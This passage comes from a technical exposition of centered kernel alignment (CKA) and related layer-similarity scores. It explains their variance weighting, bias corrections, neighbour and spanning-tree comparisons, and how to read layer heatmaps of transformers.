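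Kornblith and colleagues deliberately left out invariance to all invertible linear maps because of their theorem, mentioned earlier, about layers with at least as many features as rows. Three tokens in a stream five numbers wide illustrate the proof. The three token vectors at one layer are linearly independent, so two more vectors can be added to make a set of five that spans the space. The same can be done at the other layer. Exactly one linear map sends the first set of five to the second, and that map is invertible. It sends each token's vector at the first layer to its vector at the second, whatever those vectors are.

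If a score is unchanged by every invertible linear map, it must treat any two full-rank layers as identical once their width reaches the number of tokens. Centering removes one dimension, so for centered data this starts at a width one less than the number of tokens. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the directions along which two layers correlate most, has this invariance. On a 1,024-token prompt in a residual stream 4,096 dimensions wide, it would give a perfect score to any two full-rank layers.

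### Why large directions decide the score

CKA avoids this problem by taking the relative size of directions into account. How much weight each one gets becomes visible when the centered Gram matrix is split into its principal directions:

$$K_c=\sum_i\lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top,\qquad L_c=\sum_j\mu_j\,v_jv_j^\top.$$

The list $u_i$ contains one number per token, the token's position along the $i$th principal direction of the first layer, rescaled so that the whole list has length 1. The number $\lambda_i$ is the variance along that direction, times $n-1$. The second layer has its own lists $v_j$ and variances $\mu_j$. Comparing one term $u_iu_i^\top$ with one term $v_jv_j^\top$ repeats the one-feature calculation, and the products of their entries add up to $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$. Adding all the combinations gives

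$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The squared overlap $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$ is 1 if the two directions order and space the tokens identically, and 0 if the tokens' positions along them are uncorrelated. CKA weights each squared overlap by the product of the two directions' variances, so a shared direction with 50 times the variance of another at both layers counts 2,500 times as much.

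For example, suppose that each of two layers has one dominant direction with half of the variance and 50 minor directions with 1% each. The layers might share only the dominant direction, with no overlap among the rest, or they might share only the minor ones. CCA, taken as the average squared correlation, weights all 51 directions equally and gives the opposite verdict in both cases:

| What the layers share | Linear CKA | CCA |
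|---|---|---|
| The dominant direction only | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The 50 minor directions only | 0.02 | 0.98 |

In the first row, half of the variance has been completely rearranged, but CKA falls by only 0.02, to 0.98. A CKA of 0.98 does not mean that 98% of anything matches, nor does it show that the low-variance directions match. A later block could depend heavily on one of those directions if it has large weights on it.

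Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting partly on the grounds that networks trained from different random starts reproduce the large directions. The size of a direction also affects training, because gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first, at least in linear models. A score with the wider invariance would not distinguish two networks that agree only in their large components from two that agree only in their small ones.

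The researchers also examined how much of the space two networks agree on. For two image networks trained from different starts, they took the principal directions of one network's Gram matrix and checked whether the other's Gram matrix acted on them in the same way. It did so only for the largest directions. In the average-pooling layer just before the output, which has 64 features, the networks shared about 10 directions, matching the number of image classes. The researchers left open whether another weighting would suit some uses better.

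Residual streams can be far more lopsided than this, since a single outlier token may account for most of a layer's variance. The weighting then makes the CKA score depend almost entirely on that token.

### The evidence from matching layers

The historical case for CKA is based on the layer-matching test mentioned earlier, in which layer 5 of one network should be most similar to layer 5 of its retrained copy. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score identified the right layer. There are nine candidates, excluding the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

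Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time. CCA scored 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on how the researchers averaged the correlations, and two refinements of CCA scored at most 15.1%. Linear regression scored 45.4%. HSIC without the final normalisation scored only 22.2%, presumably because it favours layers with large activations.

The same test on transformers is cited much less often. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English-to-German translation encoders, each with 12 sublayers alternating between attention and feed-forward blocks, and compared them on the 75,804 tokens of 3,000 sentences. Every score passed, with results well above the 8% expected from guessing. The table gives the results for the vectors after each residual addition, which are closest to the residual stream of a language model.

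| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformer encoders, after the residual addition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |

Linear CKA, the version that nearly everyone adopted, did clearly worse here than CCA, the method it was meant to replace. The data had 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of features, so the theorem against CCA did not apply. Linear CKA beat CCA, 95.6% to 87.8%, at another point in the sublayer, directly after a step that rescales each feature separately. CCA cannot detect such rescaling. At that point, CKA showed that attention sublayers resembled one another more than they resembled feed-forward sublayers, a pattern that CCA missed.

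The transformer result doesn't discredit CKA, but it means we can't use the 99.3% figure to predict how well linear CKA works on a residual stream. The transformers were also small translation models, and matching layers across models is a different task from judging how much one layer changes its input.

In a second experiment, Kornblith and colleagues made a plain convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers, up to a total of 66. The deepest version was less accurate than the original (91.3% against 93.9%), and more than half of its layers had high CKA similarity to the last one. To check whether these layers added anything, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's output. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the similar layers did seem to add little. These networks had no residual connections, however, and CKA showed no such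 stretch of similar layers in networks that had them.

### Bias from few rows and many features

The calculation so far treats the tokens in the table as the entire population. If they are a sample from a larger body of text, the standard formula tends to overstate the similarity.

The diagonal of the Gram matrix raises the score even when the two layers are unrelated. Each diagonal entry is a token's dot product with itself, which is a squared length and therefore positive at every layer, so the products of diagonal entries always add to the score. In the three-token example, they contributed 5 of the 9 points. Their influence shrinks with more tokens, because only $n$ of the $n^2$ entries are on the diagonal. It grows with the number of features, because the dot products between unrelated vectors become small compared with the squared lengths.

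Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated the effect on pure noise. They filled one matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random numbers and compared it with other random matrices of 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The true similarity was zero throughout. They also cite an approximation for the expected score of two random matrices with $P_1$ and $P_2$ columns and $N$ rows, which simplifies to

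$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{N+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{N+1}{P_2}\right)}}.$$

For that set-up, the formula gives 0.07 with 10 columns, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.71 with 250,000. The score approaches 1 only if both matrices have many more columns than rows. Two random matrices with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, the size of a 1,024-token prompt in a stream 4,096 wide, would score 0.80. With 10,000 rows, they would still score 0.29.

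The bias is usually smaller in real layers, because their variance is not spread evenly over all features. The participation ratio, $\gamma=(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, measures how many directions effectively share the variance. If two layers have the same $\gamma$ and their token vectors are of roughly equal length, the measured CKA is about $(c+g)/(1+g)$, where $c$ is the true CKA and $g=\gamma/n$. For random data, $\gamma$ is close to the full width. The layers with one dominant and 50 minor directions have a $\gamma$ of only 3.9, so with 1,024 tokens the bias would be less than 0.01.

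When $g$ is 1, true values of 0.2 and 0.9 become 0.6 and 0.95, so the bias also reduces the contrast in a heatmap. The layers of one transformer have the same width but can differ in $\gamma$, in which case the bias also differs between layers.

Murphy and colleagues found the same problem in brain research, where there are often few images and many measurements. They compared two image networks with people's brain responses to the same pictures, recorded by fMRI for 720 images and by MEG (a magnetic method) for 1,854. Then they shuffled the brain data so that the responses no longer matched the images. Standard CKA hardly fell for fMRI and did not fall at all for MEG, so most of the score did not depend on which image a person was looking at. The corrected version dropped to zero after shuffling. On the unshuffled data, it showed a small positive similarity for fMRI and none for MEG.

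The correction uses an estimator of HSIC that Song and colleagues published in 2007. It sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero, which gives $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and adjusts the centering to match:

$$\text{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

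Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so $\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1$ is the sum of all entries of $\tilde K$. The estimator needs at least four tokens, and its average over many samples equals the true HSIC. Using it for all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can fall below zero when there is little similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that shuffling the rows many times and calibrating against the resulting scores gives nearly the same values.

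Debiased CKA is not strictly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not unbiased. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance, HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L), which has an unbiased estimator because it involves no ratio, but they don't claim that it is better in general. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that the error from the ratio was small in their tests.

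Chun and colleagues were more concerned about the opposite error, scores that are too low. If a researcher records only $Q$ neurons out of many, debiased CKA is multiplied by about $1/(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{Q})$ when both systems have the same $\gamma$ and $Q$. With 200 recorded neurons and a $\gamma$ of 300, two perfectly matching systems would score 0.40. This is a serious problem for brain recordings. In a language model, every feature of the stream is available, so the error affects a comparison of two layers only if someone keeps a subset of the features to save computation.

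### One name for several scores

Standard and debiased CKA often appear under the same name, and other versions exist. The standard and debiased scores can differ greatly, even with only four tokens. For example, the tokens could have the values 3, 1, −1, −3 at one layer and 3, −1, 1, −3 at another, so that the middle two swap places.

| HSIC estimator | Treatment of each token's pairing with itself | CKA |
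|---|---|---|
| Standard (Gretton and colleagues, 2005) | Included | 0.64 |
| Lange and colleagues (2022) | Dropped after centering | 0.39 |
| Unbiased (Song and colleagues, 2007) | Dropped before an adjusted centering | −0.04 |

Every row here uses the same data, though four tokens are far too few for a real estimate. With many tokens and few effective directions, the three versions give similar scores.

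Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code that accompanied five papers and found 12 distinct versions of CKA. They ran these versions on 100 pairs of artificial data sets, each with 40 rows and 20 features, in which the second set was a copy of the first with varying amounts of noise added. The scores for a single pair varied widely between versions. No fixed conversion, such as multiplying by a constant, converted one version's scores into another's, so two studies that use different versions may rank the same pairs of layers differently.

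Versions of CKA differ in the kernel, the HSIC estimator and the form of the final number. Some packages report the angle whose cosine is CKA, because angles behave like proper distances. The standard score of 0.64 for the four tokens becomes 0.88 radians, and a larger angle means the layers are less alike.

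## Are these scores local, and in what sense do they miss structure?

Sakajo and colleagues criticize layer comparisons for capturing only "local pairwise relationships", mainly with cosine similarity in mind. In the same paper, they describe CKA as a way to compute "global inter-layer similarity", although they still list it among the "non-structural" metrics.

*When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the words differently. It compares the layers of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, using linear CKA for "global structural similarity" and cosine for "sample-wise directional alignment". It therefore treats CKA as both global and structural, while the paper discussed above treats it as global but not structural.

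Much of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "local" and "structure". "Local" can mean that a score compares each token only with itself across layers, or that small distances between tokens determine the result. "Structure" can mean the arrangement formed by all pairs of tokens, or the order of the tokens in the text. Whether the criticism is right depends on the meanings used and the score being criticized.

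### Each token with itself, or tokens with one another

Position-wise cosine similarity fits the description in the criticism, because none of its terms relates one token to another.

The description does not fit CKA. With 1,024 tokens, CKA uses the relations within all 523,776 pairs of different tokens at each layer.

If a rotation turns every vector by 90 degrees, as in the earlier example of "river", "bank" and "loan", the mean cosine is 0, but CKA is 1 because the distances between tokens stay the same.

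The word "pairwise" is also confusing because a pair in position-wise cosine is one token at two layers, while a pair in CKA is two tokens at one layer. Sakajo and colleagues want a score to include relations of this second kind. Their own method, which links the tokens of each layer into a tree, also starts from a table of similarities between pairs of tokens. Whether a score misses structure therefore depends on which pairs it uses and how it combines them, not simply on the fact that it uses pairs.

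### Small distances or large ones

Dot products make it hard to see how near and far tokens contribute to CKA, but CKA can also be written in terms of distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use this form to study why papers disagree about whether different models converge on a common representation. If $D$ is the table of squared distances between tokens, then

$$K_c=-\tfrac12\,HDH,$$

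where $H$ is the centering matrix. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two layers' centered tables of squared distances.

Large distances strongly influence this cosine. Before centering, a distance ten times as long has an entry 100 times as large, and the cosine then multiplies each entry in one table by the matching entry in the other. A score that depended mainly on local relations would give more weight to short distances.

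In an extreme example, six tokens form two groups at layer A, with a, b and c on one side and d, e and f on the other. Layer B is the same, except that b and c swap their second coordinates, and so do e and f.

| Token | Layer A | Layer B | Nearest token at A | Nearest token at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | b | c |
| b | (10, 1) | (10, 3) | a | c |
| c | (10, 3) | (10, 1) | b | a |
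| d | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) | e | f |
| e | (−10, 1) | (−10, 3) | d | f |
| f | (−10, 3) | (−10, 1) | e | d |

Every token has a different nearest neighbour at layer B. Yet linear CKA is 0.9998 and the mean raw cosine is 0.988.

To compute CKA by hand, first subtract the mean vector, (0, 4/3). The first coordinate then has a sum of squares of 600 at both layers, and the second has 9.33. The products of the second coordinates at the two layers add up to only 1.33. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the feature form of CKA gives

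$$\frac{600^2+1.33^2}{600^2+9.33^2}=0.9998.$$

The second coordinate holds all the differences between tokens in the same group, but it hardly affects the result. This is the effect of the weighting by variance described earlier, and it also appears in the distances. Six of the 15 token pairs lie within a group, but they account for only 0.8% of the total squared distance at layer A.

CKA is 0.02 when computed on a, b and c alone, and the same on d, e and f alone. CKA is therefore sensitive to the rearrangement within each group, but the distance between the groups outweighs it when all six points are included. Moving the groups closer together lowers the score from 0.996, with first coordinates of 5 and −5, to 0.87, with 2 and −2, although the same six neighbours still change.

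The bias correction does not help here. The debiased CKA of the six tokens is also 0.9998, because the two layers share their largest distances.

Cosine similarity is high for another reason. The two vectors of token b, (10, 1) and (10, 3), are about 10 long and 2 apart, so the angle between them is 11 degrees. Centering the vectors first barely changes the mean cosine (0.987), because the two groups lie on opposite sides of the mean, far from it. This score does not weigh distances between tokens, small or large.

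A brain study illustrates how much one direction can matter in real data. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, examined the brain activity of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs. For each brain region, they made a table of how differently the region responded to each pair of images, and correlated these tables between people. This method, called representational similarity analysis, is closely related to CKA.

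In one region at the side of the brain, the leading axis of the shared pattern separated images with people or animals from the rest. Removing that axis lowered the agreement between people by 30.4%. Removing the leading axis lowered it by 8.0% in early visual cortex and by 3.7% in a region that responds to scene layout. The researchers warn that subtle dimensions may contribute little to a global comparison even when they matter for behavior. Two regions can depend on their leading axis to very different degrees, so equal scores can reflect different amounts of detail, although these percentages don't measure CKA in a language model.

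### A sum over pairs, or the arrangement they form

A CKA score of 1 describes the whole arrangement even though it is built from pairs, which the criticism also assumes is impossible.

CKA is exactly 1 only if one layer's centered Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other's. The squared distance between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$, so all the squared distances at one layer are then the same multiple of those at the other. Pairwise distances determine the whole arrangement, so the two layers contain the same cloud of points, apart from its position, orientation and overall size. Nearest neighbours, clusters, spanning trees and topological features such as loops must all match, because they depend only on relative distances.

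Even a position-wise cosine of 1 at every token does not guarantee that nearest neighbours are preserved. Suppose three tokens on a line move from 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 3 and 4. Every cosine is 1 because each vector still points the same way, but the middle token's nearest neighbour changes from the first token to the last. The change lowers CKA from 1 to 0.86.

Shi and colleagues prove that some kinds of agreement between layers imply others. Their first proposition assumes that no two distances within a layer are equal. If two layers have the same distances up to a common scale, they also have the same order of distances from shortest to longest. Each token then ranks the others in the same order of closeness in both layers, so it has the same k nearest neighbours for every k. The layers also share a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all tokens with the smallest total length.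 The tree depends only on this order, because the standard method for building it goes through the links from shortest to longest and accepts each one that does not close a loop.

If two layers give every token the same neighbours for every number of neighbours, they also give the same rankings, but the other implications do not work in reverse. Two layers can have the same ranking for every token and still have different trees. For example, Shi and colleagues place four points almost in a rectangle, at (0, 0), (2.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1). The tree uses the two short sides and the upper long side, of length 2. Moving the second point to (1.9, 0) makes the lower long side shorter than the upper one, so the tree uses the lower side instead. Each point still ranks the other three in the same order, because no point's ranking includes both long sides. CKA between the two arrangements is 0.995.

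Two layers can also have the same tree but different nearest neighbours. If several tokens lie along a line and the first one moves far away, the tree still joins each token to the next, but the first token may no longer be among the second token's two or three nearest neighbours.

A CKA of exactly 1 is therefore a stricter condition than identical neighbours or identical trees. But no two layers of a trained model will score exactly 1, and a score just below 1 does not guarantee that their neighbours or trees match. Shi and colleagues note that CKA can approach 1 for unrelated representations while neighbour overlap stays at chance. In the earlier example of two random matrices with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, standard CKA would be about 0.80, but a token's ten nearest neighbours would overlap by 10/1,023 on average, or about 1%. Debiasing fixes this problem, but not the one in the six-token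 example.

We can work out how close to 1 CKA must be to guarantee the order of two neighbours. First, scale both centered Gram matrices to length 1. If their cosine is $1-\varepsilon$, the matrices are $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ apart. Whether token $i$ is closer to $j$ or to $k$ depends on the difference between two squared distances,

$$K_{kk}-K_{jj}-2K_{ik}+2K_{ij}.$$

This difference uses six entries of the symmetric matrix, each with a weight of 1 or −1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can change by at most $\sqrt6\times\sqrt{2\varepsilon}=\sqrt{12\varepsilon}$ between the two layers. If the original difference is larger than that, the order of the two neighbours stays the same.

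At layer A, token b is at a squared distance of 1 from a and 4 from c, a difference of 3. Dividing that by the Frobenius norm of the centered Gram matrix, about 600, gives 0.005. CKA would have to be at least 0.999998 to guarantee that b is also closer to a than to c at the other layer.

The requirement becomes much stricter with more tokens. Suppose a layer has 1,024 tokens and a participation ratio of 10, meaning that about ten directions share the variance. Consider a token and two neighbours whose squared distances from it differ by 5% of the average squared distance between tokens. To guarantee that the neighbours keep their order, CKA would have to be within about eight billionths of 1. This is a worst case, in which the whole difference between the layers falls on those three tokens. In practice, a change probably spreads over many tokens, and most neighbours may keep their order at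 much lower scores, but we can't tell from the score alone whether they do.

### When every neighbour stays the same and CKA falls

CKA can also fall when the neighbours and the spanning tree do not change. Suppose four tokens lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7 at one layer, and at 0, 1, 10 and 100 at the next. The distances between pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 at the first layer, and 1, 9, 10, 90, 99 and 100 for the same pairs at the second. The pairs stay in the same order by distance, so the rankings, neighbours and spanning tree stay the same.

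With one feature per layer, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions, which is 0.90 here. The score falls because the last token has moved disproportionately far from the others, raising its share of the variance from 63% to 74%.

The three examples give every combination of high and low scores except both low:

| Change between layers | Mean raw cosine | Linear CKA | Tokens that keep their nearest neighbour |
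|---|---|---|---|
| Six tokens, swaps within each group | 0.988 | 0.9998 | 0 of 6 |
| Four tokens on a line, uneven stretching | 1 (leaving out the token at 0) | 0.90 | 4 of 4 |
| Six tokens, rotation by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

Neither CKA nor cosine similarity reliably shows whether neighbours have changed. Of the three changes, the stretching gets the lowest CKA score even though it preserves every neighbour, and the swaps score almost the same as the rotation. Cosine similarity gives the rotation the lowest score.

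In this example the fall to 0.90 is mild, and stretching the line much further would only bring CKA down to about 0.84. Shi and colleagues prove that the fall can be far greater in many dimensions. They start with tokens whose vectors all have length 1, and replace every squared distance $d^2$ with

$$2-2e^{-\beta d^2/2},$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the distortion. The new distances still belong to a possible set of vectors, and they keep their order because the formula always turns a larger distance into a larger one. When $\beta$ is small, CKA is close to 1. As $\beta$ grows, all the tokens become almost equally far from one another, with only tiny differences left to preserve the order. CKA then approaches $\sqrt{\gamma/(n-1)}$, where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the original layer and $n$ is the number of tokens.

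For 1,024 tokens and a participation ratio of 10, the limit is about 0.10. Two layers could have all the same neighbours and tree links and still have this score. The distorted version generally needs as many dimensions as there are tokens, and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has enough.

Real layers are likely to differ in both ways at once, with some systematic bending of the distances and some irregular changes. Shi and colleagues separate the two. They write the second layer's squared distances as $\phi(D)$ plus a residual, where the function $\phi$ always increases and the residual is random. For many tokens,

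$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{\text{CKA of }D\text{ with }\phi(D)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\varsigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the residual and $\varsigma$ is the overall spread of the bent distances after centering. If the residual is a tenth of the spread, it lowers CKA by only 0.5%. Nearest neighbours respond to a different comparison. They change when the residual is large enough to carry tokens across the boundary between a token's neighbours and the rest, and the gaps there can be far smaller than the overall spread. Bending, in contrast, affects CKA but leaves every neighbour in place. The formula assumes that the residuals of different pairs are independent, which is unlikely to be strictly true when many pairs share a token.

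Shi and colleagues measured how much bending occurs in practice on 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, given images and their captions. They first fitted a straight line to predict one model's squared distances from the other's. Allowing any increasing curve instead explained a further 0.04% of the discrepancy at the middle layers and 0.12% at the last layer (medians over the pairs), so almost all of the remaining disagreement was irregular. In a second test, on image networks trained with two different objectives, an increasing curve removed a median of 15% of the discrepancy left by the straight line.

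Pure bending, as in the four-token example, therefore seems to explain little of the difference between these models. It could matter more between the layers of one transformer, where token vectors grow with depth and individual ones can become extremely long.

### Are spanning trees more global?

Comparisons of similarity scores often mix up the scale at which a score compares distances with whether it requires their sizes to match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes this point about earlier work on convergence between models. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only which tokens are close, while CKA gives most weight to large distances and also requires distances to match in size. When the two scores disagree, either difference could be the cause. In the six-token example the cause is scale, and in the four-token example it is CKA's requirement that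 sizes match.

The paper tests the two properties independently. It compares neighbour sets to measure local agreement and minimum spanning trees to measure global agreement. For each, it adds a version that also requires the lengths of the shared links to match. It found convergence between models at both scales when the measure considered only which links were shared, but this convergence weakened considerably as the lengths had to match more closely.

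It is debatable whether a minimum spanning tree measures global structure. The tree is global in that it connects all the tokens, but it uses short links wherever possible. Shi and colleagues prove that it always contains the link from each token to its nearest neighbour, again assuming that no two distances are equal, because every token needs at least one link to the rest and this is the shortest available. These links make up at least half of the tree.

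In the vision and language models, links between nearest neighbours made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that the two models' trees had in common. Most of the overlap between trees therefore repeated the overlap between nearest neighbours. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, also matched more often than expected by chance in 93% of the pairs at the middle layers and in all of them at the last layer. So the trees shared some large-scale structure, but it was a small part of the score.

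The two measures are not interchangeable, however. In the six-token example, no token keeps its nearest neighbour, yet three of the tree's five links can stay the same. Layer A connects the first group as a–b–c and layer B as a–c–b, so both chains contain the link between b and c. The other group also keeps one link. The fifth link joins the two groups. Each layer has three equally short options for it, and it matches if we choose the same one both times. The resulting 60% overlap is a more useful warning than a CKA of 0.9998, but it also does not show that every nearest neighbour has changed.

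The trees that Sakajo and colleagues build in *StructLens* follow an extra rule, which is that links can only run from earlier to later tokens in the text. The proof and percentages above are for trees without this rule, so they do not directly apply to StructLens.

### The order of the tokens in the text

CKA and position-wise cosine both treat the tokens of a text as an unordered set of labelled points, so neither measures the structure introduced by the rule about earlier and later tokens.

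Reordering the inputs in the same way for both layers changes neither score. The average cosine similarity stays the same because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. For CKA, the reordering turns the Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ into $PKP^\top$ and $PLP^\top$, where $P$ is the permutation matrix. The entry for any two inputs moves to the same position in both matrices, so the sum of the products of matching entries does not change, and neither do the matrices' Frobenius norms. This also holds with centering, because the mean vector does not depend on the order of the rows.

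Suppose the six tokens appear in a text in the order a, b, c, d, e, f. Tokens that are next to each other in the text are then mostly close together in the residual stream too. If the tokens had the same vectors but appeared in the order a, d, b, e, c, f, adjacent tokens would always be in opposite groups. This would change how text order relates to distance in the residual stream, but both scores would stay the same.

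Shuffling the words before giving the text to the model would change the vectors it computes, and could change either score. Sakajo and colleagues found that their trees showed more connections within short spans of text in the middle layers, and that shuffling the input tokens weakened this pattern. Neither CKA nor cosine could reveal the pattern directly, because neither uses the tokens' positions in the text.

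Like these two scores, ordinary nearest-neighbour overlap and ordinary spanning trees stay the same when we renumber the tokens. StructLens depends on token order because of its rule about the direction of links, not because it uses trees.

### Which version of the criticism holds

Sakajo and colleagues' criticism is correct, as they state it, for position-wise cosine similarity. Very high cosines for every token do limit, as a side effect, how much the angles between tokens can change, but they don't limit how much the distances can change.

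CKA's main weakness is the influence of large distances, so calling it local is backwards. A more accurate criticism is that a CKA score below 1 can hide a complete rearrangement of tokens that are close together in representation space, and that the score never depends on where the tokens appear in the text.

The remedy also depends on which weakness matters. If a few large distances dominate the score, computing CKA separately within groups of tokens, as with a, b and c above, can reveal structure that the overall score misses, and it requires no trees. If the question is whether a layer organises its tokens by their order in the text, the comparison has to include the tokens' positions, and removing the dominant distances will not help.

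## Layer heatmaps of real models and what produces their blocks

Researchers usually compute a similarity score for every pair of layers and plot the results as a layer heatmap, a square grid in which the color of the cell in row 5 and column 20 shows the score for layers 5 and 20. Runs of similar layers appear as bright blocks, which many papers interpret as stages of processing. But CKA depends heavily on large distances, so a single token vector with a very large norm can also produce a block.

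### How to read a heatmap

Each cell on the diagonal compares a layer with itself, so its score is 1. The grid is symmetric across the diagonal because the order of the two layers doesn't affect the score. Scores usually fall as the layers get further apart.

A block is a square of high scores along the diagonal with much lower scores around it. The layers in a block resemble one another but not the layers just outside it. A sharp edge means the representation changes a lot between two adjacent layers. On a plateau, the scores along one row stay almost constant over many layers.

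A heatmap can have a bright region that isn't a block. If each layer adds an equally large update unrelated to the others, the upper layers look alike in CKA, just as they do in cosine similarity. Gahtan and colleagues derive a CKA score of $i/j$ for layers $i<j$ in this case. Layer 10 then scores at least 0.9 only with layers 9 and 11, while layer 30 does so with every layer from 27 to 33. The upper layers therefore form a wide bright region without a sharp edge.

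The color scale also affects how sharp a block's edge looks. A drop of 0.05 in similarity is obvious on a scale from 0.9 to 1 and almost invisible on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Blocks in vision transformers and fine-tuned encoders

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared CKA heatmaps of image models, using activation matrices with one row per image. The convolutional networks (ResNets) had distinct lower and higher stages. The vision transformers were much more uniform, with far greater similarity between lower and higher layers. Their heatmaps also had a fine grid pattern. The heatmaps included normalisation layers and the hidden activations of MLP blocks as well as block outputs, so the grid probably comes from alternating between different kinds of vectors.

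"Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?" tested whether residual connections caused the uniform similarity across layers by training vision transformers without those connections in one block. Removing them split the heatmap in two at that block, with very little similarity between the layers before it and the layers after it. When the altered block was in the middle of the network, performance dropped by a modest 4%.

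Gahtan and colleagues tried something similar with small 12-layer language models trained on Shakespeare's text, letter by letter. They multiplied the residual stream by a fixed factor before each addition. The average CKA between adjacent layers was 0.96 with a factor of 1, 0.95 with 0.75, and 0.52 with 0.25. But the models with factors of 0.5 and 0.25 failed to learn more than letter frequencies, so their darker heatmaps could partly reflect failed training.

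Clear blocks appeared in language models after fine-tuning, which is further training on one task. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) studied three encoders (models that read a whole text at once) on 12 tasks. Each row of the data they compared was one text, represented by the token the model uses for classification. Before fine-tuning, the scores in ALBERT fell gradually as the layers got farther apart. After fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, roughly the first 10 layers formed one block and the last 14 formed another.

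Almost all the fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models had two such blocks, but the ELECTRA models mostly did not. The researchers suspected that the layers in the later block contributed little. In support of this, discarding the top four layers of a RoBERTa model trained on Yelp reviews lowered its score only from 96.1 to 95.5.

ALBERT's layers all share the same weights, so each applies the same function, yet the heatmap still splits into two blocks. An edge between blocks therefore does not require two kinds of layer, because the same function can have a different effect once its input has changed enough.

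The later block could also have a simple geometric cause. Many of the tasks involve sorting texts into a few classes. In layers where the classes are far apart, the distance between them can account for most of the variance. Any two such layers would then have a CKA close to 1, as in the earlier example of six tokens in two groups, even if they arranged the texts within each class differently. The block would reflect little more than where in the model the classes separate.

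### Three phases in language models?

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports three blocks, which it calls feature extraction, compression and specialisation. The study tested GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model on Wikipedia text, using CKA with RBF kernels.

The names are based mainly on another measurement. Fu and colleagues estimated the best linear map from each layer's vectors to the next layer's and counted the directions it preserved to a meaningful degree. In GPT-2, this count fell from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then climbed steadily to 756 at layer 11. The middle of the network does seem to compress its input by this measure, although the size of the effect depends on the cut-off for counting a direction as preserved. At layer 3, the count ranged from 64 to 507 across the cut-offs they tried.

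The CKA evidence is weaker because the text gives no CKA values, no rule for placing the boundaries, and no name for the model behind the heatmap. One caption also describes CKA between adjacent layers as peaking at the phase boundaries, when it should dip at the edge of a block. Even three clear blocks would only show which layers resemble one another, not what the layers do or whether the middle ones compress anything. The paper takes the more specific roles it assigns to GPT-2's layers, such as "syntax analysis", from earlier research.

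Lee and colleagues tracked how the heatmap of OLMo 3 7B changed as the model learned to reason. They again used all the tokens of all the texts as rows, and they measured 11 points in each layer. Layers 8 to 14, which they associate with reasoning, became less similar to the rest of the model. Similarity within this span rose early in training and then fell below its starting level, so someone looking only for bright blocks in the final heatmap could have missed the span.

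Layers whose weights changed more also did not tend to shift position more. Across 12 comparisons in the six sets of models, the median rank correlation between the two changes was −0.014.

Blocks also occur in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) plots linear CKA and the average absolute cosine side by side for six such models, averaged over their data sets. Four of the six had clear blocks. Some pairs of layers had a high cosine but a low CKA. The paper attributes this to attention stretching some directions more than others, but a large component shared by all rows could have the same effect if the vectors were not centered before computing the cosine. The models were also more sensitive than language models to swapping layers, so layers were not interchangeable just because they were in the same block.

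### What effective depth measures

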